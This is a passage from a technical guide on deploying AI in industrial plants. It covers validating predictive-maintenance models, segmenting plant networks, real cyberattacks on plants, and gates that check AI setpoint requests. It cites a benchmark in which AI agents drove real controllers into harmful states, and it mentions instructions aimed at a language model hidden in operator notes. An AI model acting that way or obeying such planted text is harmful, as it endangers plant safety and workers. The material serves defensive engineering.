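A model that can be safe as an addition to the inspection schedule can be dangerous as a replacement for it. Suppose technicians now visit all 500 pumps every month and find seven of the ten that are about to fail. The table shows the average number of unexpected failures per month, assuming the advertised sensitivity of 90% in one column and only 60% on this site's pumps in the other.

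| | Model catches 90% | Model catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits only | 3 | 3 |
| Visits and model | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Model only | 1 | 4 |

The model reduces surprise failures in both columns when it is added to existing inspections. If it replaces them, surprise failures either fall by two-thirds or rise by a third, depending on the model's sensitivity, which the plant may not know. A plant therefore needs much better evidence to replace inspections than to add warnings.

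The middle row is optimistic because it assumes that the technicians and the model miss different failures. Both might miss a crack that causes no vibration. The bottom row is optimistic too, because technicians also top up oil, tighten bolts and notice leaks on neighbouring equipment during their visits. That work helps keep the plant's failure rate at 2% a month, so the rate may rise when the visits stop.

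A less drastic option is to let the model decide which machines get attention first. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a system that, in an evaluation at 14 sites, sorted about 1,500 machines and other assets into "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data". Many fell into the last category, and staff used the results to decide what to review, not to automate decisions. A plant that adopts such categories should keep the full schedule for every machine with too little data, because software that treats those machines as normal would cancel inspections where the least is known.

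### Too few failures, and repairs that hide the rest

The 500 pumps have about 120 failures a year, but these are divided among bearings, seals and motors, and among several pump designs. Some combinations of part and design may fail only once or twice a year. The calculation in the section on inspection shows that 299 failures with none missed are needed to support a miss rate below 1%. Collecting that many for one type of fault could take decades.

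A low miss rate in a small test can be misleading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), a model missed one of 25 simulated engines that needed maintenance and gave three false alarms. That is a 4% miss rate, but with only 25 such engines, the true rate could be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence.

Maintenance removes much of the evidence about how long parts last. If a plant replaces a seal after 12 months, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a record censored, and *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes censoring as the dominant case in predictive maintenance. Suppose two of ten seals fail, after six and eight months, and the plant replaces the other eight at month 12. The average life of the failed seals is seven months. A planner who used only that figure would replace most seals far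 too early. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) warns about this bias.

Its remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each replaced seal as having lasted at least 12 months. Nine of ten seals survive the failure at month six, and eight of the remaining nine survive the one at month eight:

share surviving 12 months = 9/10 × 8/9 = 80%

This corrects the bias but gives no estimate for month 13, because no seal in the data was that old. A plant that has always replaced its seals every year therefore can't use these records to justify an 18-month interval.

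Sensor data from healthy machines is less useful than its volume suggests, because much of the evidence of damage appears late in a part's life. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates that, in theory, if damage grows in an assumed pattern typical of bearings, records of only the first half of each life contain about 3% of the information in complete records, so a developer would need 32 times as many to get the same information. Simulated benchmarks avoid this problem in a way that real data usually cannot. In the turbofan data used by *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), every engine runs until it fails, whereas the records of real fleets come largely from engines that have not failed.

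Once a model is in use, its warnings affect the records too. If technicians replace a bearing after each warning, the pump keeps running whether or not the warning was right. If the plant counts every such replacement as a success, its statistics won't show any false alarms. The workshop should open the old bearing and record how much damage it finds. For cheap pumps with a standby, the plant can also keep its normal inspections and run the model in shadow operation, so that its warnings don't influence inspections or repairs.

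### Leakage between training and test data

Every bearing has its own vibration pattern, partly unrelated to any fault. If recordings of one bearing appear in both the training and the test data, a form of data leakage, a model can label the test recordings by matching them to that bearing, without having learned the signs of damage.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of testing models on the same bearings used to train them. The researchers kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test recordings. On a widely used dataset from Case Western Reserve University, a model that took raw vibration signals had an AUROC of 63% on bearings it had never seen, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. It scored 100% on the bearings from its training data, running under different loads. On data from Paderborn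 University, the corresponding scores were 54% and 87%.

Most published results in this field are flawed because the same bearing could appear in both the training and test data. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, all with headline results of at least 94%. Eight had split their recordings at random and nine by operating condition, such as load, and both methods allow this overlap. One did not describe its method. In further experiments, models trained on more bearings did better on new ones, even when the total amount of training stayed the same. The number of machines used to train a model is therefore more informative than the hours of data.

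Laboratory data also differs from plant data because researchers often damage bearings deliberately and run them on a test bench at steady speeds, while a factory pump may handle varying liquids next to a vibrating compressor. A model that passes on the bench still needs testing on the plant's own machines.

### Tests that match the decision

The plant should split its data by machine, so that all recordings from a given pump are in the same set, either training or test. It should also split by time, training on data up to a certain date and testing on data from afterwards. A split by machine alone can miss the effects of a new lubricant or product, because all the pumps may have changed over together. Calculating averages or choosing settings from the full dataset before splitting it leaks information from the test set into training.

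As with product defects, results need to be reported separately for each type of failure. On a dataset from the University of Ottawa, Vieira and colleagues set their best model to catch 90% of each type of bearing fault. The false-alarm rate was between 6.5% and 9.1% for damage to the inner ring, outer ring and balls, but 46.3% for the cage, which keeps the balls apart. At that rate, the 490 healthy pumps in the example would trigger about 227 false warnings a month. A plant that raised the alarm threshold to avoid them would miss more cage faults.

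If planners use the model's probabilities, these have to be calibrated, so that about one in five pumps given a 20% chance of failing do fail. A remaining-life estimate needs a range, and a 90% range should contain the actual failure nine times out of ten. If a model estimates that a pump has 140 days left, with a range of 60 to 220, the next inspection should come well before day 60, since waiting until day 120 would rely on the pump lasting to the middle of the range.

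Finally, the team compares the model with the existing schedule on the same machines over the same months, because a model can beat other models in a published ranking and still find fewer failures than a technician with a stethoscope. The team counts the failures that technicians found and the model missed, and those that the model found and technicians missed.

### Performance on machines the model has never seen

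In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) built a benchmark from 24 public datasets covering equipment such as bearings, engines, batteries and wind turbines. Where the data allowed, they tested models only on machines absent from the training data. An AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, reimplemented methods from 20 published papers.

On the Paderborn bearings, three methods with published accuracies of 99.7% to 99.9% reached 58% to 67% when Chen and colleagues tested them. All three mistook inner-ring damage on a new bearing for outer-ring damage. Chen and colleagues could not obtain the original data splits and relied on the papers' descriptions, so the comparison may not be exact. The drop is still consistent with the leakage that Vieira and colleagues found.

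Remaining-life results can also understate errors, because papers on simulated turbofan engines commonly cap the remaining life at 125 cycles. An engine with 200 cycles left counts as having 125, which removes the hardest predictions. With the cap, three of the four methods that Chen and colleagues tested had typical errors of 14 to 19 cycles. When they rebuilt all four to predict the true remaining life of the same engines, the errors were 31 to 37 cycles. Even on engines within 125 cycles of failure, where the cap doesn't change the correct answer, the errors were 25 to 34 cycles. A planner who relied on the published figure and booked a repair 20 cycles before the predicted failure would sometimes be too late.

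The agent did better when it designed its own model for each dataset. Within a two-hour limit, its models had on average 43% less error than a simple baseline, and only 6 of the 30 implementations of published methods beat them. But 8.6% of its runs produced a model worse than the baseline, and two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on one dataset. A plant may soon be able to get a custom model for every pump at little cost, but it would still have to test each one separately, because a good result on one pump is little evidence that the next pump's model will work.

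### Field results from nine factories

The study by Poland and colleagues is stronger evidence than most because it uses recorded production data. The data came from 72 similar machines in nine factories of one company over 24 months, with 81 sensor channels per machine. The researchers counted a failure as confirmed when at least two of the operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records agreed. They trained the model on 43 machines, tuned it on 14 and tested it on the remaining 15. At 30 days, it had a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 82%, ahead of all 18 alternatives.

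In 27% of the test cases, a failure followed within 30 days, so the precision would be lower at a plant where failures are rarer. The false-alarm rate works out to about 7% from the published average precision, or 17% from the average accuracy. The two differ because the researchers averaged each measure separately over the test machines. At a failure rate of 2%, the precision would be between 9% and 20%.

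The test also provides less evidence than its thousands of hourly forecasts suggest, because they cover only 15 machines and each forecast shares 719 of its 720 hours of data with the one before. Every factory contributed machines to the training data, so the model's performance at a new factory is unknown. The company's production efficiency rose from 78% to 90% during the two years, but Poland and colleagues do not credit the model with the improvement, since the company also changed its maintenance schedules, operator practices and processes, and had no comparison factories. Their results support using the model to add warnings on machines of this type, but not to cancel inspections, because it missed about one in five cases.

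### Wear, weather or falsified readings

A maintenance model tends to classify unusual readings as wear, but an intruder may have falsified them. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) tested whether software can tell the difference. The study simulated an oil site with four wells and 15 instruments, and compared the readings with a physical model of how pressure, flow and temperature should relate.

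The system detected all the falsified data in the main test, usually within two hours. It identified the cause correctly 42% of the time when the alarm sounded and 73% of the time six hours later. Its wrong diagnoses at the time of the alarm attributed the readings to a faulty instrument or the weather. Using illustrative costs, sending uncertain cases to an analyst had a lower expected cost than relying on the software's best guess. When the simulated intruder knew how the checks worked, the system detected fewer than half of the cases.

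Aljumaily and colleagues also moved the system unchanged to a simulated site with different wells and a warmer climate. It failed there, raising about ten times as many false alarms as intended. Refitting the physical model to normal data from the new site restored its performance. They had no field data, and real sites would probably differ from each other more than the simulated ones did.

A reading that an intruder has falsified to look like wear would lead to a work order, and a technician might replace a good sensor while the intruder still had access. False readings that make equipment look healthy are worse, because the plant could postpone an inspection based on them. Before a long deferral, a technician should take a reading with a handheld instrument that has no connection to the plant network. If it differs from the installed sensor's reading and calibration doesn't explain the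 difference, the technician should tell the security team.

### The generator in the joint guidance

In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company considering AI maintenance for an industrial generator. The system should detect potential failures 30 days ahead. To count as a success, it must reduce downtime by 25%, lower maintenance costs by 15% and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The stated risk is that the company might replace equipment too early.

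Premature replacement wastes money, but a missed failure could be far worse. The company loses some production if the generator only reduces the electricity bill, but if it powers the cooling pumps when the grid fails, a missed failure could leave a reacting vessel without cooling. The case requires "reliable predictive failure detection" and specifies that erroneous alarms should be rare, but it sets no limit on missed failures.

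The company could even meet the downtime target without predicting anything. Suppose the generator is out of service for 100 hours a year, 60 for scheduled inspections and 40 for breakdowns. Cancelling half the inspections would reduce the total to 70 hours, a 30% improvement. If this led to one extra two-week breakdown every ten years, average downtime would rise by about 34 hours a year, more than the 30 saved, but nine out of ten annual reviews would still show the 30% improvement.

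Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies tell owners to understand the expected false negatives and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data, they suggest using statistics to flag unusual predictions. That would reveal a sudden burst of warnings, but not a model that keeps giving ordinary predictions for a failing generator.

The company should therefore also measure missed failures and set a rule for responding to them. For instance, after any serious failure without a warning, it could return to the original inspection schedule until an engineer has explained the miss. If the company has several generators, it should keep some on the original schedule for comparison, which was not possible in the nine-factory study.

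### Inspections that should not wait for a prediction

A pump that runs all day produces a steady supply of evidence about its condition. Most safety equipment does not, because it stands idle until something goes wrong. A shutdown valve that has seized in the open position gives the same readings as a working one. Plants should not lengthen the interval for any of the following on the strength of a prediction alone:

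- proof tests of the safety instrumented system, from the sensor to the final valve
- tests of relief valves, gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency generators
- inspections of pressure vessels and hazardous pipework for cracks and thinning walls
- checks of machine guards, emergency stops, brakes and lifting equipment.

With a working alarm, the reactor in the section on hazard analysis had an accident rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, against a target of 1 × 10⁻⁵. If a planner reduces testing of the safety instrumented system and the relief valve from every year to every second year, each becomes about twice as likely to fail when needed, and the accident rate rises fourfold to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. This exceeds the target even if the model's predictions about the pumps were all correct.

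A prediction can still bring one of these inspections forward. To postpone one, the responsible engineer needs direct evidence, such as past test results for the same equipment, and has to recalculate the risk with the longer interval. If a law or permit sets the interval, the plant also needs any approval required to change it.

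## Connecting business and plant networks without opening a path to the controllers

The AI systems in the previous sections all need measurements from the plant, and many of them run on office computers or in a vendor's cloud. To send measurements to those systems, the plant has to connect its network to outside networks. If that connection also carries traffic into the plant, an intruder may be able to send commands straight to a controller, even if the plant has tested the model thoroughly.

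### Zones and conduits

The usual framework for designing these connections is ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. It groups equipment into zones and the communication links between zones into conduits, each with shared security requirements. Under part 3-2, the owner defines the zones, assesses what an attack on each could do, and sets a target security level for every zone and conduit.

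The security levels describe the threats that the defences should withstand. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple tools. Level 3 covers attacks by skilled people who know control systems, and level 4 covers attacks by people who have those skills and extensive resources. Security levels are unrelated to safety integrity levels, despite the similar numbering.

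Zones don't have to follow the Purdue levels. For example, two controllers at level 1 belong in different zones if one runs a reactor and the other runs a labelling machine. Part 3-2 requires owners to separate control equipment from business systems, and safety-related equipment from other controls. If they can't separate the safety equipment, the whole zone counts as safety-related.

The hypothetical resin plant might have five zones: the business network, a buffer network, site operations (with the MES and historian), the reactor controls and the safety instrumented system (SIS). For each conduit, the engineers record which programs use it, what data it carries, which side opens the connection, and what happens to production if the conduit fails. Project teams tend to forget the last item, although the effect on production determined how much two of the companies described later in this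 section lost.

An AI platform can undo this work without anyone redrawing the zones. If it reads from both the reactor and the labelling machine through an account that can also write to both, it becomes a conduit between them. An intruder who gets into the poorly protected labeller may then reach the reactor through the platform. The plant can give the platform read-only access, or protect the labeller as strictly as the reactor, which would be expensive.

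### Buffer networks and brokered transfer

Most designs place a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the business and plant zones. It has a firewall on each side, and no connection passes straight through. A planner who wants yesterday's vessel temperatures gets them from a copy of the historian in the buffer network. The real historian sends new values to the copy, and the plant-side firewall rejects any connection the copy tries to open. An intruder who takes over the copy can read or falsify its data but has no permitted route to the controllers.

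Engineers and vendors working remotely on plant equipment log in through a jump host, a locked-down computer in the buffer network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, recommends making the jump host the only entry point for remote access. The jump host should require multi-factor login, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password.

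A jump host is unsafe if the logins that lead to it are weak. In 2025, intruders entered a large Polish heat and power plant through a remote-access portal that did not require a second factor. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, says the portal offered shortcuts to the jump hosts, some with the username and password already filled in.

Some files have to travel inward, such as software updates and new versions of a model. Brokered transfer lets them in without a direct connection between the two networks:

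1. A data scientist signs the new model file digitally and places it on a server in the buffer network.
2. The server checks the signature, scans for malware and rejects any unexpected file type.
3. A plant computer fetches the file at a time that the plant has chosen.
4. A control engineer tests the model away from production before installing it.

The server can confirm that the file is the one the data scientist signed, but not that the model gives good answers. CISA suggests a similar arrangement for security software, in which a staging server downloads updates and passes them on so that plant computers never contact the supplier's cloud directly.

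### One-way gateways

A firewall uses rules to control which way data can flow, so a mistake in the rules or a flaw in its software can open a path back into the plant. A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to let data flow only out of the plant. A typical one has a light source on the plant side, a light detector on the other side and a single optical fibre between them. Because the plant side has no detector, no signal can return through the gateway, whatever software an intruder controls.

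A one-way gateway can't return the replies that most network protocols use to confirm that data has arrived, so it needs a server at each end. The sending server confirms receipt to the historian and transmits the data, and the receiving server builds a copy of the historian. But the receiving server cannot request that a lost message be sent again.

If the resin plant exports 2,000 measurements every second, it sends 172.8 million values a day. At an illustrative loss rate of one in a million, about 173 values would go missing each day. Sending everything twice would reduce this to about one value every 16 years if losses were independent, but they usually aren't, because both copies are lost if the receiving server is restarting. The sending server should therefore number its messages, so that the receiving server can report gaps and someone at the plant can resend the data.

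### Attacks on business systems that stopped production

Several well-documented attacks show what these barriers can and can't prevent. On 19 March 2019, an attack encrypted PCs and servers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, and staff had to rebuild them from backups. The worst-affected business was Extruded Solutions, which makes aluminium profiles. Two days after the attack, it was running at about half its normal capacity (Norsk Hydro, 2019). After a week it had reached 70–80%, but its Building Systems unit was still almost at a standstill, according to a company update quoted in Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*.

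After that week, Norsk Hydro (2019) estimated its losses so far at NOK 300–350 million. Its final estimate, in *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, was around NOK 800 million, or about $93 million at the 2019 exchange rate. The company's other businesses produced close to normal amounts because staff could switch to manual procedures, though these took much more work.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) responded to a cyberattack in 2025 by shutting down all its systems worldwide. It announced the incident on 2 September (JLR, 2025). JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September while the factories were still idle, lists the first systems to return as those for supplier invoices, spare-parts logistics and finance. JLR began restarting its factories in phases on 8 October (JLR, 2025), but production returned to normal only by mid-November, according to its results for the following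 quarter (JLR, 2026).

Estimates of JLR's losses differ because they measure different things. In the quarter to September, JLR recorded £196 million in costs directly related to the attack and a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items. For the full year, JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million on the same basis, down from £2.5 billion. US tariffs, weaker sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models also reduced both results, so neither measures the damage from the attack alone.

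The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reports that it affected about 5,000 businesses. To help its suppliers, JLR set up a £500 million scheme that paid them when it scheduled production instead of later.

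A one-way gateway would have helped little if the factories needed orders, parts lists or shipping documents from the systems that were down. CISA therefore advises designing each segment of a plant network so that its critical functions can run without outside networks. An AI scheduler in the cloud adds another dependency on outside networks. The resin plant could keep the last approved schedule and its recipes on a plant server and practise running for several days without the business network.

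### Attacks that reached industrial devices

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of an industrial plant. They gained remote access to the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to reprogram the controllers, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. A press article reposted by InfoSec News describes two shutdowns, in June and August, and reports that the owners blamed the first on a mechanical problem. In a government alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) warned that attackers with access to a safety network could install and run malicious code there.

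Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, told Control Global that the customer had connected the SIS to the buffer network at the enterprise level (*First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*). A manufacturer has reasons to blame its customer, but such a connection is a serious design error whoever made it, because it undermines the independence that an SIS needs to count as a protection layer.

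On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged devices at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Each farm had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that anyone on the internet could reach and that required no second factor at login. Many of the devices behind it still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted files from others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms.

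The same day, an attacker stopped the steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attacker's route back to one of the wind farms. That farm had a mobile router on a private cellular network run by the grid operator. The heat plant had a controller on the same network that still used its default administrator password. A configuration error let any device on the network contact any other. The attacker explored the plant from that controller for a week, then stopped several other controllers and locked them with a password.

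The heat plant's main firewall had blocked the attacker's login attempts, but the attacker got around it through the private cellular network. The grid operator had required wind farms to use a simple serial link for its own data but set no rules for the router's administration page. According to CERT Polska, this is the first known attack to reach a plant through such a network, and similar configurations are common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

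The attacker was active from about 5:30 to 10:10. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30, while the attacker was still active. They reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. Customers kept their heat and electricity.

| Incident | What crossed into the plant | Duration | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | The loss of business systems | Worst-hit business still at 70–80% after a week | About NOK 800 million |
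| JLR, 2025 | The loss of business systems, which JLR shut down itself | Five weeks' halt, normal by mid-November | £196 million in direct costs in one quarter |
| Triton, 2017 | Malicious code for safety controllers | At least two months between the first shutdown and discovery | Two plant shutdowns |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Corrupted software and delete commands | Damage done in one day | Remote control lost, generation unaffected |
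| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Stop commands to controllers | Attacker active for nearly five hours | Short outage, no customers cut off |

These cases also show why it is hard to measure what share of plant intrusions begin in IT. The heat plant's staff at first blamed a contractor working on site, and reported the event only for information. Surveys miss attacks that the victims recorded as a mechanical fault or a contractor's mistake. The share also depends on whether an internet-facing gateway at a wind farm counts as IT or OT. The heat plant's attacker came in through another company's equipment, and many surveys would have no category for that.

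An intruder who can communicate with a controller may no longer need much expertise to exploit it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents network access to real commercial controllers running simulated processes. In 75 of 240 trials, the agents pushed the process into a harmful state and kept it there for at least 30 seconds. The best of the five models succeeded in 38 of its 48 trials. These results weaken the argument that an obscure industrial protocol is protection enough, but they don't show that an agent could have broken into a plant, because the trials started with network access.

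### How AI projects get around the boundary

AI projects tend to create the same kinds of openings, usually for convenience. The table lists each kind with a sign that plant staff can look for and a remedy.

| Opening | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud link from the plant floor | A SIM card in a control cabinet, or traffic from a machine straight to the internet | Send the data through the buffer network and block other routes |
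| Shared login | One password opens both office email and an engineering workstation | Separate accounts and login servers for the plant |
| Vendor remote access | An account that works all year, or the same password at several sites | A jump host, a second login factor and access only for an agreed period |
| Two-way data platform | A cloud account can publish a value that plant equipment reads | A separate outgoing service that accepts no messages from the cloud |
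| AI built into a device | The device contacts an unfamiliar address, or a function fails without the internet | A local version, or an off switch that the plant controls |
| Service account that can write | A test write from the AI system's account succeeds on a spare controller | Read permission only, for named measurements |

Products often come with their own cloud link. For example, a maintenance supplier may install vibration sensors with a built-in cellular modem to avoid a long discussion about firewalls. If the sensors also connect to the plant network, the modem bypasses the buffer network, as the router and controller did in Poland. CERT Polska recommends trusting a private cellular network that the company doesn't control no more than the internet, and allowing only listed connections between it and the plant.

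CISA advises against any direct link between the login systems of IT and OT, although data teams like shared logins because staff need only one account. It warns that intruders who steal passwords from an office network can use them to move into the plant. The plant also needs emergency accounts that work when the normal login system is down, because an operator locked out of a control screen during an upset is a safety problem. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends strict auditing of those accounts.

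Two-way data platforms are harder to judge from a network diagram. In many of them, the vessel's controller publishes the vessel's temperature to a message service, and the AI model reads it there. The same service may also carry messages to the controller under another heading. An engineer who checks only the firewall would see one outgoing connection from the plant, but commands can return through that connection. The project team therefore also has to check the permissions within the service.

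Service accounts, which programs use to log in, can also have too many permissions. An integrator may give an AI connector full rights so that everything works on the first day, and nobody reduces them later. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for each data point. Many older controllers can't do this, and most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. In those cases, a gateway in front of the controller has to interpret the industrial protocol and block write commands.

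The best time to address AI features in devices is before buying the devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to ask where the supplier hosts its models, whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and how to switch the AI off. The maintenance team can then check the answers by running a sample device with the internet blocked for a few days.

Many of these remedies follow from zero trust, the approach behind CISA's 2026 guide. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder is already inside the network and checking the identity and circumstances of every request before granting access, even for requests from inside the network. CISA wrote the guide mainly for US government organisations but states that any owner of OT can use it.

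The guide also explains why plants should not copy IT's version of zero trust. A routine network scan can knock an old controller offline. An expired certificate can stop encrypted messages, so CISA often prefers digital signatures, which reveal tampering but leave the data readable if a certificate lapses. Cutting off an infected network segment can dangerously disrupt a process that depends on it. Operators and security staff should therefore decide in advance which connections they can cut, for how long, and who gives the order.

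### A design that only pushes data out

In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no persistent access to the plant network. The resin plant could use such a design for a cloud model used to look for the causes of bad batches.

1. The historian sends 2,000 chosen measurements a second to the sending server of a one-way gateway. Controller programs and network drawings stay behind, because they would help an attacker for years.
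2. The receiving server, in the buffer network, builds a copy of the data and uploads new values to the cloud every minute.
3. The model runs every five minutes and displays its findings on a web page in the office.
4. A process engineer reads them and decides whether to propose a change through the plant's normal procedure.

At 40 bytes per value, the export uses 80,000 bytes a second, or 0.64 megabits a second, which is about 6% of the capacity of an old 10-megabit plant network. But if the sending server is down for an hour, 288 megabytes build up, and sending them at full speed would use all of the network's capacity for almost four minutes. The engineers should cap the catch-up rate so that the backlog doesn't delay control messages.

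A new reading can wait up to 60 seconds for the upload and 300 seconds for the next model run, which takes 20 seconds. The gateway adds perhaps five seconds, for a total of up to 385 seconds, compared with 380 for a two-way connection on the same schedule. A two-way connection saves far more time when returning recommendations to the plant, because software can write a new setpoint in seconds, while an engineer may not open the web page until the next morning.

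| | Two-way connection | Outgoing connection through a firewall | One-way gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Existing firewall | Existing firewall and a server in the buffer network | Gateway, a server at each end and spare parts |
| Reading to result | Up to 380 seconds | Up to 380 seconds | Up to 385 seconds |
| Result to plant | Seconds | As long as a person takes | As long as a person takes |
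| Missing data | The vendor requests it again | The server resends it automatically | Someone at the plant resends it |
| Adding a measurement | The vendor does it remotely | A plant engineer does it | A plant engineer does it |
| What an intruder in the cloud could reach | Whatever the vendor's account can reach | Possibly the sending server, through its replies | Nothing in the plant through this link |

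The outgoing connection in the middle column is cheaper than a gateway but offers less protection than its name suggests, because replies come back through it and an intruder can use them to carry commands. At the large Polish heat and power plant, attackers ran a program on an internal workstation that opened an outgoing connection to their server and let them route attacks through that connection. The firewall should therefore allow outgoing connections only from one server to one known address.

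The gateway has the highest purchase price, but staff time may cost more over its life. A data scientist who wants to try 50 more measurements has to ask a plant engineer to add them, which can delay a quick experiment by two weeks. To log in and fix the sending server, the vendor needs a temporary session through the jump host, and the plant closes that session afterwards.

The extra cost is easy to justify for a reactor that could burst, but a well-configured outgoing connection is probably enough for a labelling machine on its own network. If the model is to change setpoints automatically, the design needs a separate return path with its own checks, which the next section covers.

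### Why a one-way link does not make the answer right

A one-way link stops an intruder from sending commands back through it. A wrong answer can still reach the plant through the process engineer in the example, an emailed report, or a spreadsheet on a memory stick.

If a technician rewires two temperature probes and accidentally swaps their labels in the historian, every value recorded for vessel A comes from vessel B. The gateway transmits these values without error. The cloud model calculates that vessel A is four degrees too cold, although it is at the correct temperature of 82 °C, and recommends 86 °C. The engineer agrees, and an operator enters the new setpoint. Vessel A overheats even though no message has entered the plant from outside.

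An intruder could get the same result by breaking into the vendor's cloud and changing the number on the web page. The plant's own security staff would see nothing unusual, because the attack happened on another company's computers. If the exported data includes operators' notes, they could also contain instructions aimed at a language model, a risk that a later section discusses.

The web page should display the reading behind each recommendation and the time the plant recorded it, so that the operator can compare the reading with the control room screen before changing anything. If the page gives vessel A's temperature as 78 °C and the screen shows 82 °C, the recommendation is wrong whatever the cause. This check fails if both readings come from the same mislabelled source, so for a hazardous change the operator also needs a local gauge or a laboratory sample. The receiving server should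 mark missing values as missing, since repeating the last value would make a frozen link look like a steady process.

A one-way link also doesn't keep the data secret after it leaves the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central store of plant data can help attackers plan a more precise attack, and that readings used for training may persist in the model long after the plant would have deleted them. The contract should therefore specify where the vendor stores the data, who can read it and whether the vendor may train models on it. The plant can also send only the measurements the model needs. If the search for bad batches works as well with 300 measurements as with 2,000, the other 1,700 should stay in the plant.

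## Checking AI setpoints before controllers accept them

An optimiser that changes setpoints automatically needs a second path into the plant, because a one-way gateway is designed only to let data out. That path is safest if it carries requests instead of commands. It ends at a request gate, a program outside the AI system that accepts or rejects each requested change before it reaches a controller. The gate should follow fixed rules, so that the same request under the same plant conditions always gets the same result and engineers can test every rule.

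### One request, eight steps

In the hypothetical resin plant, the recipe sets the vessel temperature at 82 °C. The optimiser has already raised the setpoint to 82.5 °C and now requests 83.5 °C. The limits below are illustrative, and a real plant would take them from its hazard analysis.

| Step | Rule for this vessel | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the sender | A certificate identifies the optimiser, which may change only this vessel | A purchasing agent's account asks for more heat |
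| 2. Check data age and sensor health | Readings are under 60 seconds old and two probes agree within 1 °C | One probe reads 78 °C and the other 82 °C |
| 3. Check the variable and operating mode | Temperature setpoint only, during the cooking stage, for the recipe now in the vessel | A request arrives during cleaning |
| 4. Apply value and rate limits | 80–85 °C, at most 1 °C per 15 minutes, at most 2 °C from the value an operator last approved | A request for 92 °C |
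| 5. Predict the consequence | A simple heat calculation keeps the vessel below 88 °C for the next 30 minutes | A permitted setpoint on a day when the cooling water is warm |
| 6. Accept or reject | Write the whole request or none of it, then read the value back from the controller | Half of a two-part change |
| 7. Log | Record the request, the readings, the model version and the result of every check | A dispute about who changed what |
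| 8. Revert on timeout | The setpoint expires after 20 minutes unless a new request passes | A crashed optimiser that leaves its last value in force |

The request for 83.5 °C passes step 4 because it is 1 °C above the present setpoint and 1.5 °C above the approved 82 °C. Another 1 °C rise would fail because 84.5 °C is 2.5 °C above the approved value. As with the deliveries, a limit on total change stops small permitted steps from adding up to a large change.

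In step 2, the gate should read the probes itself. If the optimiser supplied the temperature along with the setpoint, an intruder in the vendor's cloud could falsify both, and the request would look consistent. In step 3, comparing recipe numbers catches some of the "plausible but wrong" values from the HAZOP.

The control system should reject an excessive setpoint, although programmers are often tempted to trim it to the nearest permitted value. An optimiser that recommends 92 °C is probably faulty, and trimming would still let it raise the setpoint from 82.5 °C to 83.5 °C now and to 84 °C a quarter of an hour later. Rejection keeps the present setpoint and leaves a record. After several rejections in a row, the control system should switch the optimiser off and call an operator.

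The timeout timer should run in the controller, so that it still works if the gate's computer fails. Whether it should restore the recipe's setpoint depends on the situation. Going from 84 °C back to the recipe's 82 °C is harmless, but if the optimiser had lowered the setpoint to 80 °C because the reaction was running hot, an automatic return to 82 °C would add heat at the wrong moment. In that case it is better to hold 80 °C and sound an alarm.

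### NAMUR's Verification of Request

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published a design for such a gate. Its NAMUR Open Architecture leaves the existing control system, called core process control, in place and adds a separate area for monitoring and optimisation software. Plant data flows out to that area through a data diode. Anything sent back must pass through Verification of Request, which the recommendation NE 178 describes.

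Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built the whole sequence on one industrial computer and tested it on a laboratory plant made of interchangeable modules. The test used one valid request and seven invalid ones.

| NE 178 step | What it does | Invalid request in the test |
|---|---|---|
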